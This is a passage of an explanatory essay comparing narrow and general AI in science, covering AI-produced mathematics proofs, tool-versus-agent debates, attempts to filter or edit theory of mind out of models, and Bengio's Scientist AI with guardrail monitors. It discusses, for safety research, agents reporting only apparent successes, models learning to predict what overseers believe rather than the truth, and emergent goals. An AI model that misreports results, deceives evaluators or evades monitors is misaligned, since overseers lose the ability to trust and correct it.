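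The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a different distinction in his 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, which was about general AI systems. He separated empirical work, such as experiments on existing models, from conceptual work, such as deciding whether an argument for a system's safety is sound. He considered empirical work easier to hand over to AI because people can check the results, while conceptual work can often be judged only by whether experts find the argument convincing. He hoped that progress on empirical work would make it safer to automate conceptual work later.

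If he is right, a STEM AI can't do conceptual alignment research, because that work requires an understanding of people. People also judge it by reading it, and Kumar and Garrabrant argued that an AI that understands its readers is hardest to audit on work judged this way. A developer can give the checkable parts of alignment research to narrow tools, which leaves the rest to human researchers, who are slow, or to general models, whose arguments may be persuasive for the wrong reasons.

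### Misuse

Narrow systems can also work well for people with bad intentions. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues, who developed AI for drug discovery, reported that in less than six hours one of their models had generated about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of the molecules, and turning a computer design into a weapon would take much more work, but the experiment alarmed them because they had spent years using such models without giving much thought to misuse.

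The model needed no goal of its own and no concept of a victim or a government. The people using it supplied all the intent. Safeguards have not kept up with the number of such tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

Having no model of minds is a disadvantage when someone tries to misuse a system. A general model can often recognise from a conversation that someone wants to hurt people, and its developers can train it to refuse. A molecule generator receives numbers and returns structures, and the numbers may look the same whether the user is a toxicologist or a terrorist. People and institutions therefore have to provide any protection, for instance by limiting who can use the most dangerous models, leaving hazardous data out of training, and requiring companies that make custom DNA or chemicals to check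 their orders and customers.

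## Why have general models taken over some scientific work and not the rest?

In July 2024, the best AI systems at olympiad mathematics were AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, specialised provers that worked in formal languages and together finished one point short of a gold medal. A year later, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. In November 2026, a mathematician working with a general model produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Yet the leading programs for predicting protein structures and the weather are still specialised.

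### From competition problems to open problems

Scores rose just as fast on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. The best result was about 5% in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected the set in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The people who wrote the problems already know the answers, so a high score does not show that a model can discover anything.

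Open problems are a better test. In May 2026, OpenAI shared an AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. Experts who read the new proofs told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A model trained on most of the literature can produce a valid proof whose main idea is somebody else's, which AlphaGeometry could not do because it was not trained on any of the literature.

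In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that about 10,000 agents running an internal model worked on the proof, which relies on an outside force pushing the fluid. The official problem statement allows such a force. The agents took 88 hours, and 17 more to formalise and verify the result, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

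A month later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That is roughly one group of results for every 11 problems, though this is not quite a success rate because OpenAI left out results it considered too minor.

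One of these results was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the zeros of the zeta function. These zeros determine how far the number of primes differs from a simple estimate. If the hypothesis is true, every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. OpenAI's model ruled out zeros with a real part above 7/8.

The proof of the full hypothesis came on 20 November from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude. Almost all of OpenAI's October results had come from a simple prompt. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Alpöge instead made repeated attempts with Claude, and his own expertise played a major part. He chose a promising approach, and Claude then went beyond the mathematics he knew well. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. A number theorist who looked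 at it wrote that "it basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years".

People might have solved the problem without AI. On the same day, another mathematician announced a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI. Others are still checking it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

### What others have confirmed

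The Riemann proof has had the most thorough formal check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day after its release. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, so nobody had to trust Claude or Alpöge to word it correctly. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is sound. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original could not interfere.

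Within a week, Anthropic researchers had used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the short version and found no errors. His explanation for human readers, written with the help of three AI models, is 265 pages long and still has gaps, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that, as of early December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize.

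A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof does not match the paper published with it. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch is probably harmless here, but it means Lean has not checked the published argument.

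OpenAI also claims to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. This is half of another Millennium problem. The company convened a committee of five outside physicists to check that the roughly one million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. They also said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* described as still unpublished.

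Confidence in the 722 manuscripts varies much more. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three within a day because of a sign error in an argument all three relied on. OpenAI also revised another 14. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said about half of the results were released without full verification. Human experts have worked through the weaker Riemann result, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) contrasts it with other recent AI proofs.

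Two later claims have had less scrutiny. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University say they have solved the version of the Navier–Stokes problem with no outside force, but nobody could fully check their paper when it appeared because a file of numerical data was missing. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of the computer science conjecture VP ≠ VNP. Three independent checkers accepted Anthropic's proof, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no public record of a full review by mathematicians.

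When no formal proof exists, experts have to read the argument. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier test on ten research problems, acknowledged that correctness in specialised fields is hard to establish without experts. Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about audits applies to these informal proofs.

### Why general models did so well in mathematics

Most mathematical knowledge exists only as informal text. The human-written proofs in Mathlib are a tiny amount compared with the journals, textbooks and lecture notes used to train a general model. This matters more for research than for olympiads, which require only school mathematics. A proof that draws on every branch of number theory requires a system trained on a wide range of mathematics.

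A general model also learns how people work through problems. In 2021, Shah thought learning this from people would be much easier than having a system discover how to reason on its own, as Garrabrant's approach requires. Each piece of good decision-making that developers supply should speed up learning, and human examples contain many. Garrabrant doubted that a system would learn much more from how people actually decide than from their ideas about how they should. Shah disagreed, but said he would not bet on it with confidence.

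The results since then favour Shah. Developers improve general models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, much as DeepMind did with AlphaProof. They have also spent enormous sums on these models, because they can sell the same model to programmers, lawyers and students. One large reservation is that nobody appears to have spent as much on a prover that learned nothing from human prose. Training on human text was therefore the cheapest route to these results, but it may not be the only one.

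It is also unclear whether what the models learned about people helped them prove theorems. Their training data included text about beliefs and motives alongside text about prime numbers, and developers who wanted the mathematics had little reason to remove the text about people. A fair test would train two equally large models, one on mathematics alone and one on everything, and compare their proofs. *Understanding AI* also raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. If so, these successes are weak evidence of how general models will perform in fields where results can't be checked quickly.

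### Why structure prediction and weather forecasting are different

Google DeepMind's GraphCast forecasts the weather using a map of about a million points, each with 227 values, such as temperature and wind speed at different heights. It takes the current map and the one from six hours earlier, predicts the map six hours ahead, and repeats this 40 times for a ten-day forecast. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* that GraphCast was more accurate than the best conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, and that a forecast took under a minute on one chip.

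A language model is badly suited to forecasting the weather directly. One global weather map contains about 236 million numbers. If a model needed three tokens for each number and wrote 100 tokens a second, it would take about 82 days to write out a single six-hour step. Nobody would use it that way, because a general model could run GraphCast or write a forecasting program instead, but the specialised program would then be making the forecast.

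GraphCast learned from 39 years of past weather, which researchers had reconstructed by combining observations with a physics simulation. Articles about storms would add almost nothing to that record. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own machine-learning model operationally in 2025, alongside its physics simulation. That model still depends on the older methods for its training data and its starting estimate of the current weather.

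The useful information for predicting protein structures is in measured coordinates and the sequences of related proteins, neither of which records anyone's reasoning. In November 2026, Isomorphic Labs still described the core of its drug-design system as a suite of simulation models. Structure predictors borrow methods from language models, but a network with the same architecture as a chatbot can be trained only on proteins.

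| Field | Question and answer | Main source of training examples | Leading approach in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A statement and an argument | Human writing and checked attempts | General models, often with a proof checker |
| Protein structure | A sequence and coordinates | Measured structures and related sequences | Specialised networks |
| Weather | The atmosphere now and later | Reconstructed past weather | Specialised networks and physics simulations |

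These fields differ more in the form of the answer, and of the knowledge needed to find it, than in how hard the problems are. General models should therefore take over more work where scientists mostly read, argue and write programs, but they have less of an advantage where a large archive of measurements already contains most of the information a system needs.

### A general model with narrow tools

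Much research includes both kinds of work. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), Swanson, Wu and colleagues combined a general model with specialised programs to look for nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that attach to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

They gave copies of GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, the roles of a laboratory's staff. One was the principal investigator, others were an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist, and another was a critic who looked for mistakes. A human researcher set the goal and gave broad feedback. The agents held "meetings" in which each contributed in turn and the principal investigator summed up. They decided to modify four known nanobodies instead of designing new ones from nothing, and they chose three programs for the job:

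1. ESM, a protein language model, judged which single changes to a nanobody's sequence looked plausible.
2. AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for groups of proteins, predicted how each changed nanobody would fit against the virus's spike protein.
3. Rosetta, a program based largely on physics, estimated how strongly the two would bind.

A formula combined the three scores. The best candidates went through the process again, gaining one mutation each round, up to a total of four. This produced 92 designs, which people made and tested in a laboratory. Two of them bound better to a recent variant, either JN.1 or KP.3, and still bound strongly to the original virus. Better binding is far from a treatment, but it was measured in a laboratory, so the result doesn't depend on the agents' arguments.

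The narrow tools made most of the discovery in the strict sense, because their scores determined which mutations were kept. GPT-4o made the plan and wrote the code that connected the programs. Biologists could have made the same plan, and the study had no human team working on the same problem for comparison. The agents' advantage was doing the work of several specialists quickly.

Using a general model also reintroduces a model of minds. ESM and AlphaFold-Multimer would give the same scores whoever read them, but the agent playing the immunologist had learned from human text and was answering a critic. This need not do any harm, but accurate tools do not guarantee an accurate report. If an agent tries 20 useless analyses, each with a 5% chance of looking successful by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. An agent that reports only the apparent successes can mislead readers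 without changing any of the tools' outputs. Supervisors can guard against this by logging every tool run and testing the chosen designs independently.

### Does competition favour agents?

In the hybrid, the general model decides which tools to run. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push developers towards such systems. He was responding to Holden Karnofsky, who had compared a safe AI to Google Maps. A tool displays the best action it finds, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought developers could usually build systems that only display the action.

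Branwen's economic argument is that people slow the process down. If one step takes a share *p* of the total time, removing it makes the whole process at most

1 / (1 − *p*)

times as fast. In high-speed trading, a human who accounts for half of the delay makes the system half as fast as it could be. People may also stop adding anything useful. When chess players first teamed up with programs, the players chose most of the moves. As the programs improved, more and more games turned on human mistakes.

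The commercial pressure to take people out of research varies greatly between sciences. If each experiment in a laboratory takes ten days and the scientists spend one more day choosing the next, replacing them with an instant agent would shorten the cycle only from 11 days to ten. If a mathematician takes a day to read what a model wrote in an hour, a proof checker that can replace her reading would shorten the cycle from 25 hours to little more than one. Mathematics is therefore a field where people have the strongest commercial reason to step aside, and where automatic checking makes it safest to do so.

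Branwen's second argument is that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system that chooses what to look at, how long to compute and which data to collect can learn more from less. Suppose a material melts somewhere between 1 and 1,000 degrees. A researcher who plans every measurement in advance needs nearly 1,000 of them to find the melting point to the nearest degree. One who starts in the middle and halves the range each time needs ten. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so the best agent should never be worse than the best tool.

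That last claim is about the best possible systems, and Branwen limits it to cases where the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. It is little help in judging which system is best for a given budget. A weather-forecasting system has few useful actions to learn, because the weather does not respond to the forecast. Much of the agency he describes is also modest. GNoME's selection of crystals to check would count, yet it did not require the system to represent a chemist. The argument supports giving scientific systems more choices within their subject, but it does not show that they need to understand people. A system that had to get permits, persuade funders or direct staff would need that understanding.

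*Tools want to become agents* describes a different route from tool to agent. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources, the tool is itself one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let the AI act. This applies to systems that plan in the real world, but not to a structure predictor, which is never asked for such a plan. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, puts more weight on companies building agents because their customers want them.

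### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler gave the best-known alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from many services, each with a bounded task, a budget and an end point. One might translate documents, another design circuits, and others develop new services. Together they could do almost anything, including improving AI, without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

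Recent mathematics only partly fits this. Drexler's services could be broad or narrow, but the hope for narrow science depends on specialised services being competitive, and in mathematics general models overtook them. But the work on Navier–Stokes had a definite question, took 88 hours and ended with a proof, which shows that a very capable system can work on a bounded task, at least if its developers can keep it to that task.

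Services can also understand people. A translator needs to understand what a speaker means, and Drexler expected some services to predict what people would approve of. His proposal mainly limits the services' goals and duration. He did not think the proposal would make agents harmless. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his remark that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". It adds that anyone who can build well-behaved general systems out of tools can probably build badly behaved ones the same way.

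### Favouring narrow AI by law

If competition favours general agents, developers who prefer narrow systems may need governments to restrict general ones. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, proposed such restrictions in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is extremely capable in one field but is neither highly autonomous nor highly general, so under his proposal it would remain legal and face lighter rules. Systems that combine all three would face strict liability, and a cap on computing power would stop developers from building the most powerful ones.

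MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². AlphaFold 2 took roughly 3 × 10²¹, which is below both limits. But ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale that was trained mainly on protein data, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ and would be just over the limit for a ban. A limit on computing power therefore needs exceptions if it is to spare narrow science. The draft allows exceptions for activities that the treaty's officials consider safe, and lists medical technology among its examples.

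Inspectors would then have to tell a narrow training run from a general one. Both use the same chips, so the inspectors would need to see the data. Checking the data is easier than judging what a finished model can do, since a file of protein sequences looks nothing like a file of conversations. It would not settle every case, because a model might learn from both proteins and papers about proteins, or a company might connect an exempt model to a general agent. Exempting every narrow system would also be a mistake, because the toxic-molecule generator described earlier was narrow.

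*LLMs as a planning overhang* raises an objection to promoting tools while restricting agents. If people will eventually build agents anyway, those agents could use all the planning ability the tools had gained by then. It might therefore be better for agents to be built early, while they are still weak. The worry is serious for general models that can write plans for anything, but a weather forecaster or a structure predictor would add much less to an agent's planning ability.

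Such laws would hurt some fields more than others. Forecasters and structural biologists could keep their best tools, while mathematicians could lose the kind of model that produced the Riemann proof. A government could exempt general models whose output goes only to a proof checker, but this would restrict their use without reducing their abilities.

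## Can a general model be kept from learning about minds?

Developers could restrict how people use a general model. More ambitiously, they could build one that can reason about all of science but has little ability to model how people think. They could leave the relevant text out of its training data, or train it on everything and remove the ability afterwards.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering has worked well on a much smaller subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged every document that contained at least two words from a list of technical terms, such as "pathogen". The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, which were 8% to 9% of the total. A milder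 filter used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They did no better than chance on the dangerous biology when they judged each possible answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on about 300 million tokens of scientific text covering the missing material. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had added safeguards after training.

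The filtered models could still use the information when it was in the prompt, and they did well on a test of 1,000 questions if they were given a passage containing the answer. A scientific model with no knowledge of people would have a similar weakness, because its users' prompts would include emails, referee reports and instructions. But understanding people is a skill as well as a set of facts, and this experiment does not show whether a prompt can supply a missing skill.

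Human thought is also much harder to filter out than dangerous biology. Few documents mention pathogens, but words such as "think", "want" and "expected" are everywhere. Even a chemistry paper may explain that earlier researchers mistook one compound for another, which describes a false belief. Removing every such document might leave too little text for the model to learn language or science from.

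A less strict filter would let a lot through. Suppose half of the 550 billion tokens come from documents that reveal something about what people believe, and a filter catches 99% of them. The model would still see 2.75 billion such tokens, about nine times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to reteach the biology they had filtered out. If such documents made up only 0.1% of the text, the same filter would let through 5.5 million tokens.

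It would also be easier to teach the model about people later. O'Brien and colleagues argue that getting good training data would be an obstacle for anyone trying to restore dangerous knowledge, since even the relatively harmless biology dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. Text about people costs almost nothing, and 300 million tokens of it is roughly 2,000 novels.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as rudeness. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that the models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour, possibly because a model needs to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it. The ability to model minds is probably more like these tendencies than like precise facts about viruses, because a model can learn it from almost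 any kind of text.

Teaching the model falsehoods does not seem to solve the problem. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding deliberately incorrect biology to the training data did not help much, and that further training on it often raised the filtered models' scores. They think the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit weaknesses in the test. On the original test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. Developers who wanted to show that a model knew nothing about minds would also need tests that it could not pass by exploiting such weaknesses.

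Developers could generate the training data instead of filtering human text. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest in *Thoughts on Human Models* that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. AlphaGeometry shows that generated data can work in a narrow field, but a broad scientific reasoner would need a generator for every science. A general model could write artificial textbooks, but it would use what it had learned about readers to choose which steps to explain and which mistakes to warn about. A model trained on these textbooks could then learn about readers from them.

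### Removing the ability afterwards

Psychologists often test theory of mind with stories about false beliefs. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If Sam has not looked inside, the right answer is that he believes it contains chocolate. In control stories, he opens the bag or somebody tells him what is in it.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parameters that matter most for such stories. They estimated how much a small change to each parameter would harm a model's answers, then excluded those that were also important for ordinary text. They replaced the remaining sensitive parameters with an average value from the same part of the network. This changed about one parameter in 100,000, though the share varied between models. Changing the same number at random had almost no effect.

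The results for five of the models show why it is hard to call this removing theory of mind:

| Model | False-belief score for stories like Sam's, before and after | Average of all eight tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66 → 32 | 61.7 → 49.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 87.5 → 96 | 60.8 → 51.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55 → 25 | 66.9 → 43.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 18.5 → 54.5 | 38.3 → 38.1 |
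| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 74 → 73 | 61.8 → 63.4 |

The edit raised the false-belief score in two of the models. The edited Llama 3 8B Instruct almost always answered correctly when Sam had not looked inside the bag, but its score when he had looked fell from 41 to 17. It may have been repeating the label more often, whatever Sam had seen. Wu and colleagues tried edits of many sizes on each model and reported the one that lowered the average most, which probably makes the effect look larger than it is.

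The edits damaged other abilities too. Most models got worse at repeating text word for word, especially long passages, and their scores fell on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to how the models keep track of word order. Most of these models mark a word's position by rotating some of the numbers that represent it, and the edits disrupted the numbers that contribute most to this. Jamba does not use this method, and Wu and colleagues found no edit that made it worse at the stories.

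A model that loses track of word order will have trouble with a story that depends on who saw what and when, so it could fail the test without losing anything specific to minds. Editing a scientific model in this way might mainly make it worse at understanding text.

The exam results give a little evidence about whether social and scientific reasoning are separate. Scores in high-school mathematics fell less than scores for judging moral scenarios, and in some cases rose. But scores for logical fallacies, which scientists need to recognise, were also among those that fell most. Better evidence of separation would be one edit that damaged reasoning about beliefs but not logic or reading, and another that did the reverse.

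Even a precise edit might not last. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes unwanted material. Further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the dangerous biology quickly undid the circuit breaking, but the filtered models stayed ignorant after the same training. Earlier research found that training a finished model often makes only a shallow change and leaves its existing abilities in place, which may explain the difference.

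Filtering and circuit breaking can work well together. Circuit breaking stopped models from using dangerous information in a prompt, which filtering could not do. But every combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried failed when they both retrained the model and gave it the relevant passage.

### Traces of people in scientific problems

If a filter removed every document about people and left only scientific problems, some of those problems would still be indirectly about people. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that it is hard even to specify the task of designing a transit system without describing its passengers. The same is true of designing a hospital ward or a medicine that patients will remember to take.

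A system can learn how people think from the problems they write, even when the problems have nothing to do with people. Suppose 80% of the correct answers in a set of physics exercises are whole numbers, because the writers wanted the arithmetic to be easy, while incorrect methods give a whole number only 10% of the time. A system has worked out two possible answers to a new exercise, 6 and 6.37, and has no reason from physics to prefer either. If 6 is correct, the chance that the correct answer is a whole number and the incorrect one isn't is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If 6.37 is correct, the chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. The odds are therefore 36 to 1 in favour of 6.

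Training would reward the system for learning how people choose the numbers in exercises, although this is a fact about the people who write them. Developers could remove this clue by changing the numbers at random. It is much harder to remove the information contained in which questions scientists ask, which approximations they accept and what they consider a satisfactory explanation.

Some of this information may also be worth keeping. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that developers may want to copy aspects of human thinking that work well, and that these could carry information about human preferences that is hard to separate out. For instance, a model that learned from scientists which explanations are simple enough to be worth testing would also learn something about scientists.

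### Relying on secrecy

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered whether hiding information about people could make an AI more honest. A system rewarded for answers that people think are correct could learn either to report what it knows or to predict what people would say. These strategies produce the same answers until people are wrong about something. If the system knew very little about people, predicting what they would say should be harder to learn.

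Christiano did not expect this to work well. Anything people have made reveals something about how they think, so the system would probably pick up some knowledge of them and could use it to predict their answers. He thought a moderate leak might be harmless, but it would make him uncomfortable. The answers that people provide for training also leak information, since they show how people understand the world.

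He also objected more generally that this approach resembles "security through obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. Security engineers distrust that practice because an attacker may find out. A good secret key is safer because it is random and would take far too long to guess. Human psychology is not random in this way, and an AI can work out parts of it from evidence. If safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an AI, that safety weakens as the AI gets better at drawing conclusions.

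It would also be difficult to check that a model had not learned about minds. Garrabrant wanted to measure whether a system's internals contain information about people. One approach is to train a second network to extract such information from the first, and train the first so that the second fails. But if the second network correctly answers that people fear snakes, the information may already have been in that network. The formal version of the test would require training AIs in many worlds where people were different, which nobody can do. Developers could use a second network trained only briefly, but the first might then easily encode information in a form the second could not extract.

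Christiano preferred methods that would work even if the AI understood both people and its own training very well. He said he might return to hiding information if everything else failed. His objection is weaker for a system of limited ability, which may never infer what its developers left out. Developers would then need to know at what level of ability they could no longer rely on the system's ignorance.

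### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a Scientist AI that is meant to keep its knowledge of people but have no goals. It could study why patients stop taking their medicine, which a system with no model of minds could not do. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is.

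The world model prefers theories that are short and fit the data well. In a common version of this rule, the weight of a theory is proportional to

2^(−*L*) × *P*(data | theory)

where *L* is the number of bits needed to write the theory down and the second term is how probable the theory makes the data. The inference machine then averages the theories' predictions according to their weights.

Suppose two theories explain how a new chemical behaves in the body. Theory A takes 10 bits to describe and gives the data a probability of 0.1, while theory B takes 12 bits and gives them a probability of 0.3. A gets a four-to-one advantage for being shorter, and B gets a three-to-one advantage for fitting the data better, so their weights are 4/7 and 3/7. If A puts the risk of serious harm at 1% and B puts it at 50%, the weighted average is 22%, whereas a system that used only the more probable theory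 would estimate 1%.

Real questions involve too many theories to average one by one, so a neural network would have to approximate the answer. Developers could train it partly on examples generated by the world model. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, whereas they think current AI systems become more prone to deception as they become more capable.

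Scientist AI would also treat human text differently from a language model trained to imitate it. If thousands of web pages claim that a supplement cures anxiety, the language model learns to repeat the claim. Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote that the supplement works" as the observation, and "the supplement works" as one possible cause of it. Another is that the writers sell supplements. To weigh these explanations, Scientist AI would have to represent what people believe and want, so it would have a model of minds.

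An overseer would expect to find representations of people inside Scientist AI, so finding them could not serve as the simple alarm that Garrabrant wanted. Scientist AI's safety would have to come from its training instead, which is supposed to reward accuracy on questions about any subject, much as AlphaFold's training rewards accuracy in its confidence score.

### LawZero's results so far

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, as TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported. It started with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method using open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading systems.

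In July 2026, his team released a paper called *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the paper's central idea, consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards the system for what happens because of its answers. For example, a system might predict whether drug trials will succeed. If it predicts failure and the company cancels the trial, a careless developer might count the prediction as correct. The system would then learn to predict failure whether or not the drug works. Under consequence invariance, the cancellation would not affect the system's reward.

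The paper's main result is a mathematical argument that, under certain conditions, this kind of training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. To cause serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and nothing in training would push it towards that. If harm required 20 answers to be wrong in a particular direction, and each independently had a 10% chance of being wrong in that direction, the probability of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. But a hidden goal could make all of them wrong together, so the argument's strength depends on whether real training meets the conditions that are supposed to prevent such a goal.

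A mathematical argument does not show that the system works. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale.

### Objections to Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent by giving it a goal and running it in a loop, just as with a language model. They propose a guardrail, a second copy of Scientist AI that estimates the probability of harm from each answer and withholds the answer if that probability is above a limit. With a limit of 5%, it would block the use of the chemical in the earlier example. This could work well while LawZero or another careful organisation runs the system, but someone who stole a copy could switch the guardrail off. Bengio and colleagues agree that laws and treaties would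 be necessary as well as technical measures.

Its predictions could also influence events, as when a forecast that a bank will fail alarms depositors and causes the failure. Suppose the bank's chance of failing is 10% if a trusted AI predicts 10%, and 90% if it predicts 90%. Both predictions are accurate, so a system optimized only for accuracy could give either one, and its choice would change the bank's chance of failing. Bengio and colleagues propose asking what would happen if the AI did not exist or its prediction had no effect. That question has only one correct answer, but the answer may be wrong for the real world if depositors read the forecast.

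Goals might also arise in training without anyone intending them. For example, a system rewarded for accuracy over many years could benefit from making the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues propose fixing the training objective in advance and keeping it independent of events in the real world, the idea that the 2026 paper develops. They still consider the emergence of goals an open research problem.

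It is also uncertain whether the method can produce a very capable system. When Bengio and colleagues described it in 2025, researchers had used the main techniques only for short theories in particular fields. A neural network may fail to find the best theory, and averaging cannot give weight to a theory the system never considered. Bengio and colleagues would include every existing scientific theory among the candidates. This would keep the system from overlooking what people already know, but would not help it find the new concepts that matter most in science.

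In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to adapt an existing general model to generate explanations and serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. They expect weaker safety guarantees from such a model because it has already learned to imitate people, including people who lie. They hope that training a new system from scratch would avoid this problem, but it would take longer and cost more.

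Bengio has argued that a guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors, so LawZero would have to keep up with companies that spend far more. In Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), he says he is increasingly confident that a technical solution is possible within a reasonable time. He acknowledges, though, that most leading laboratories are still building agents because they are under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs.
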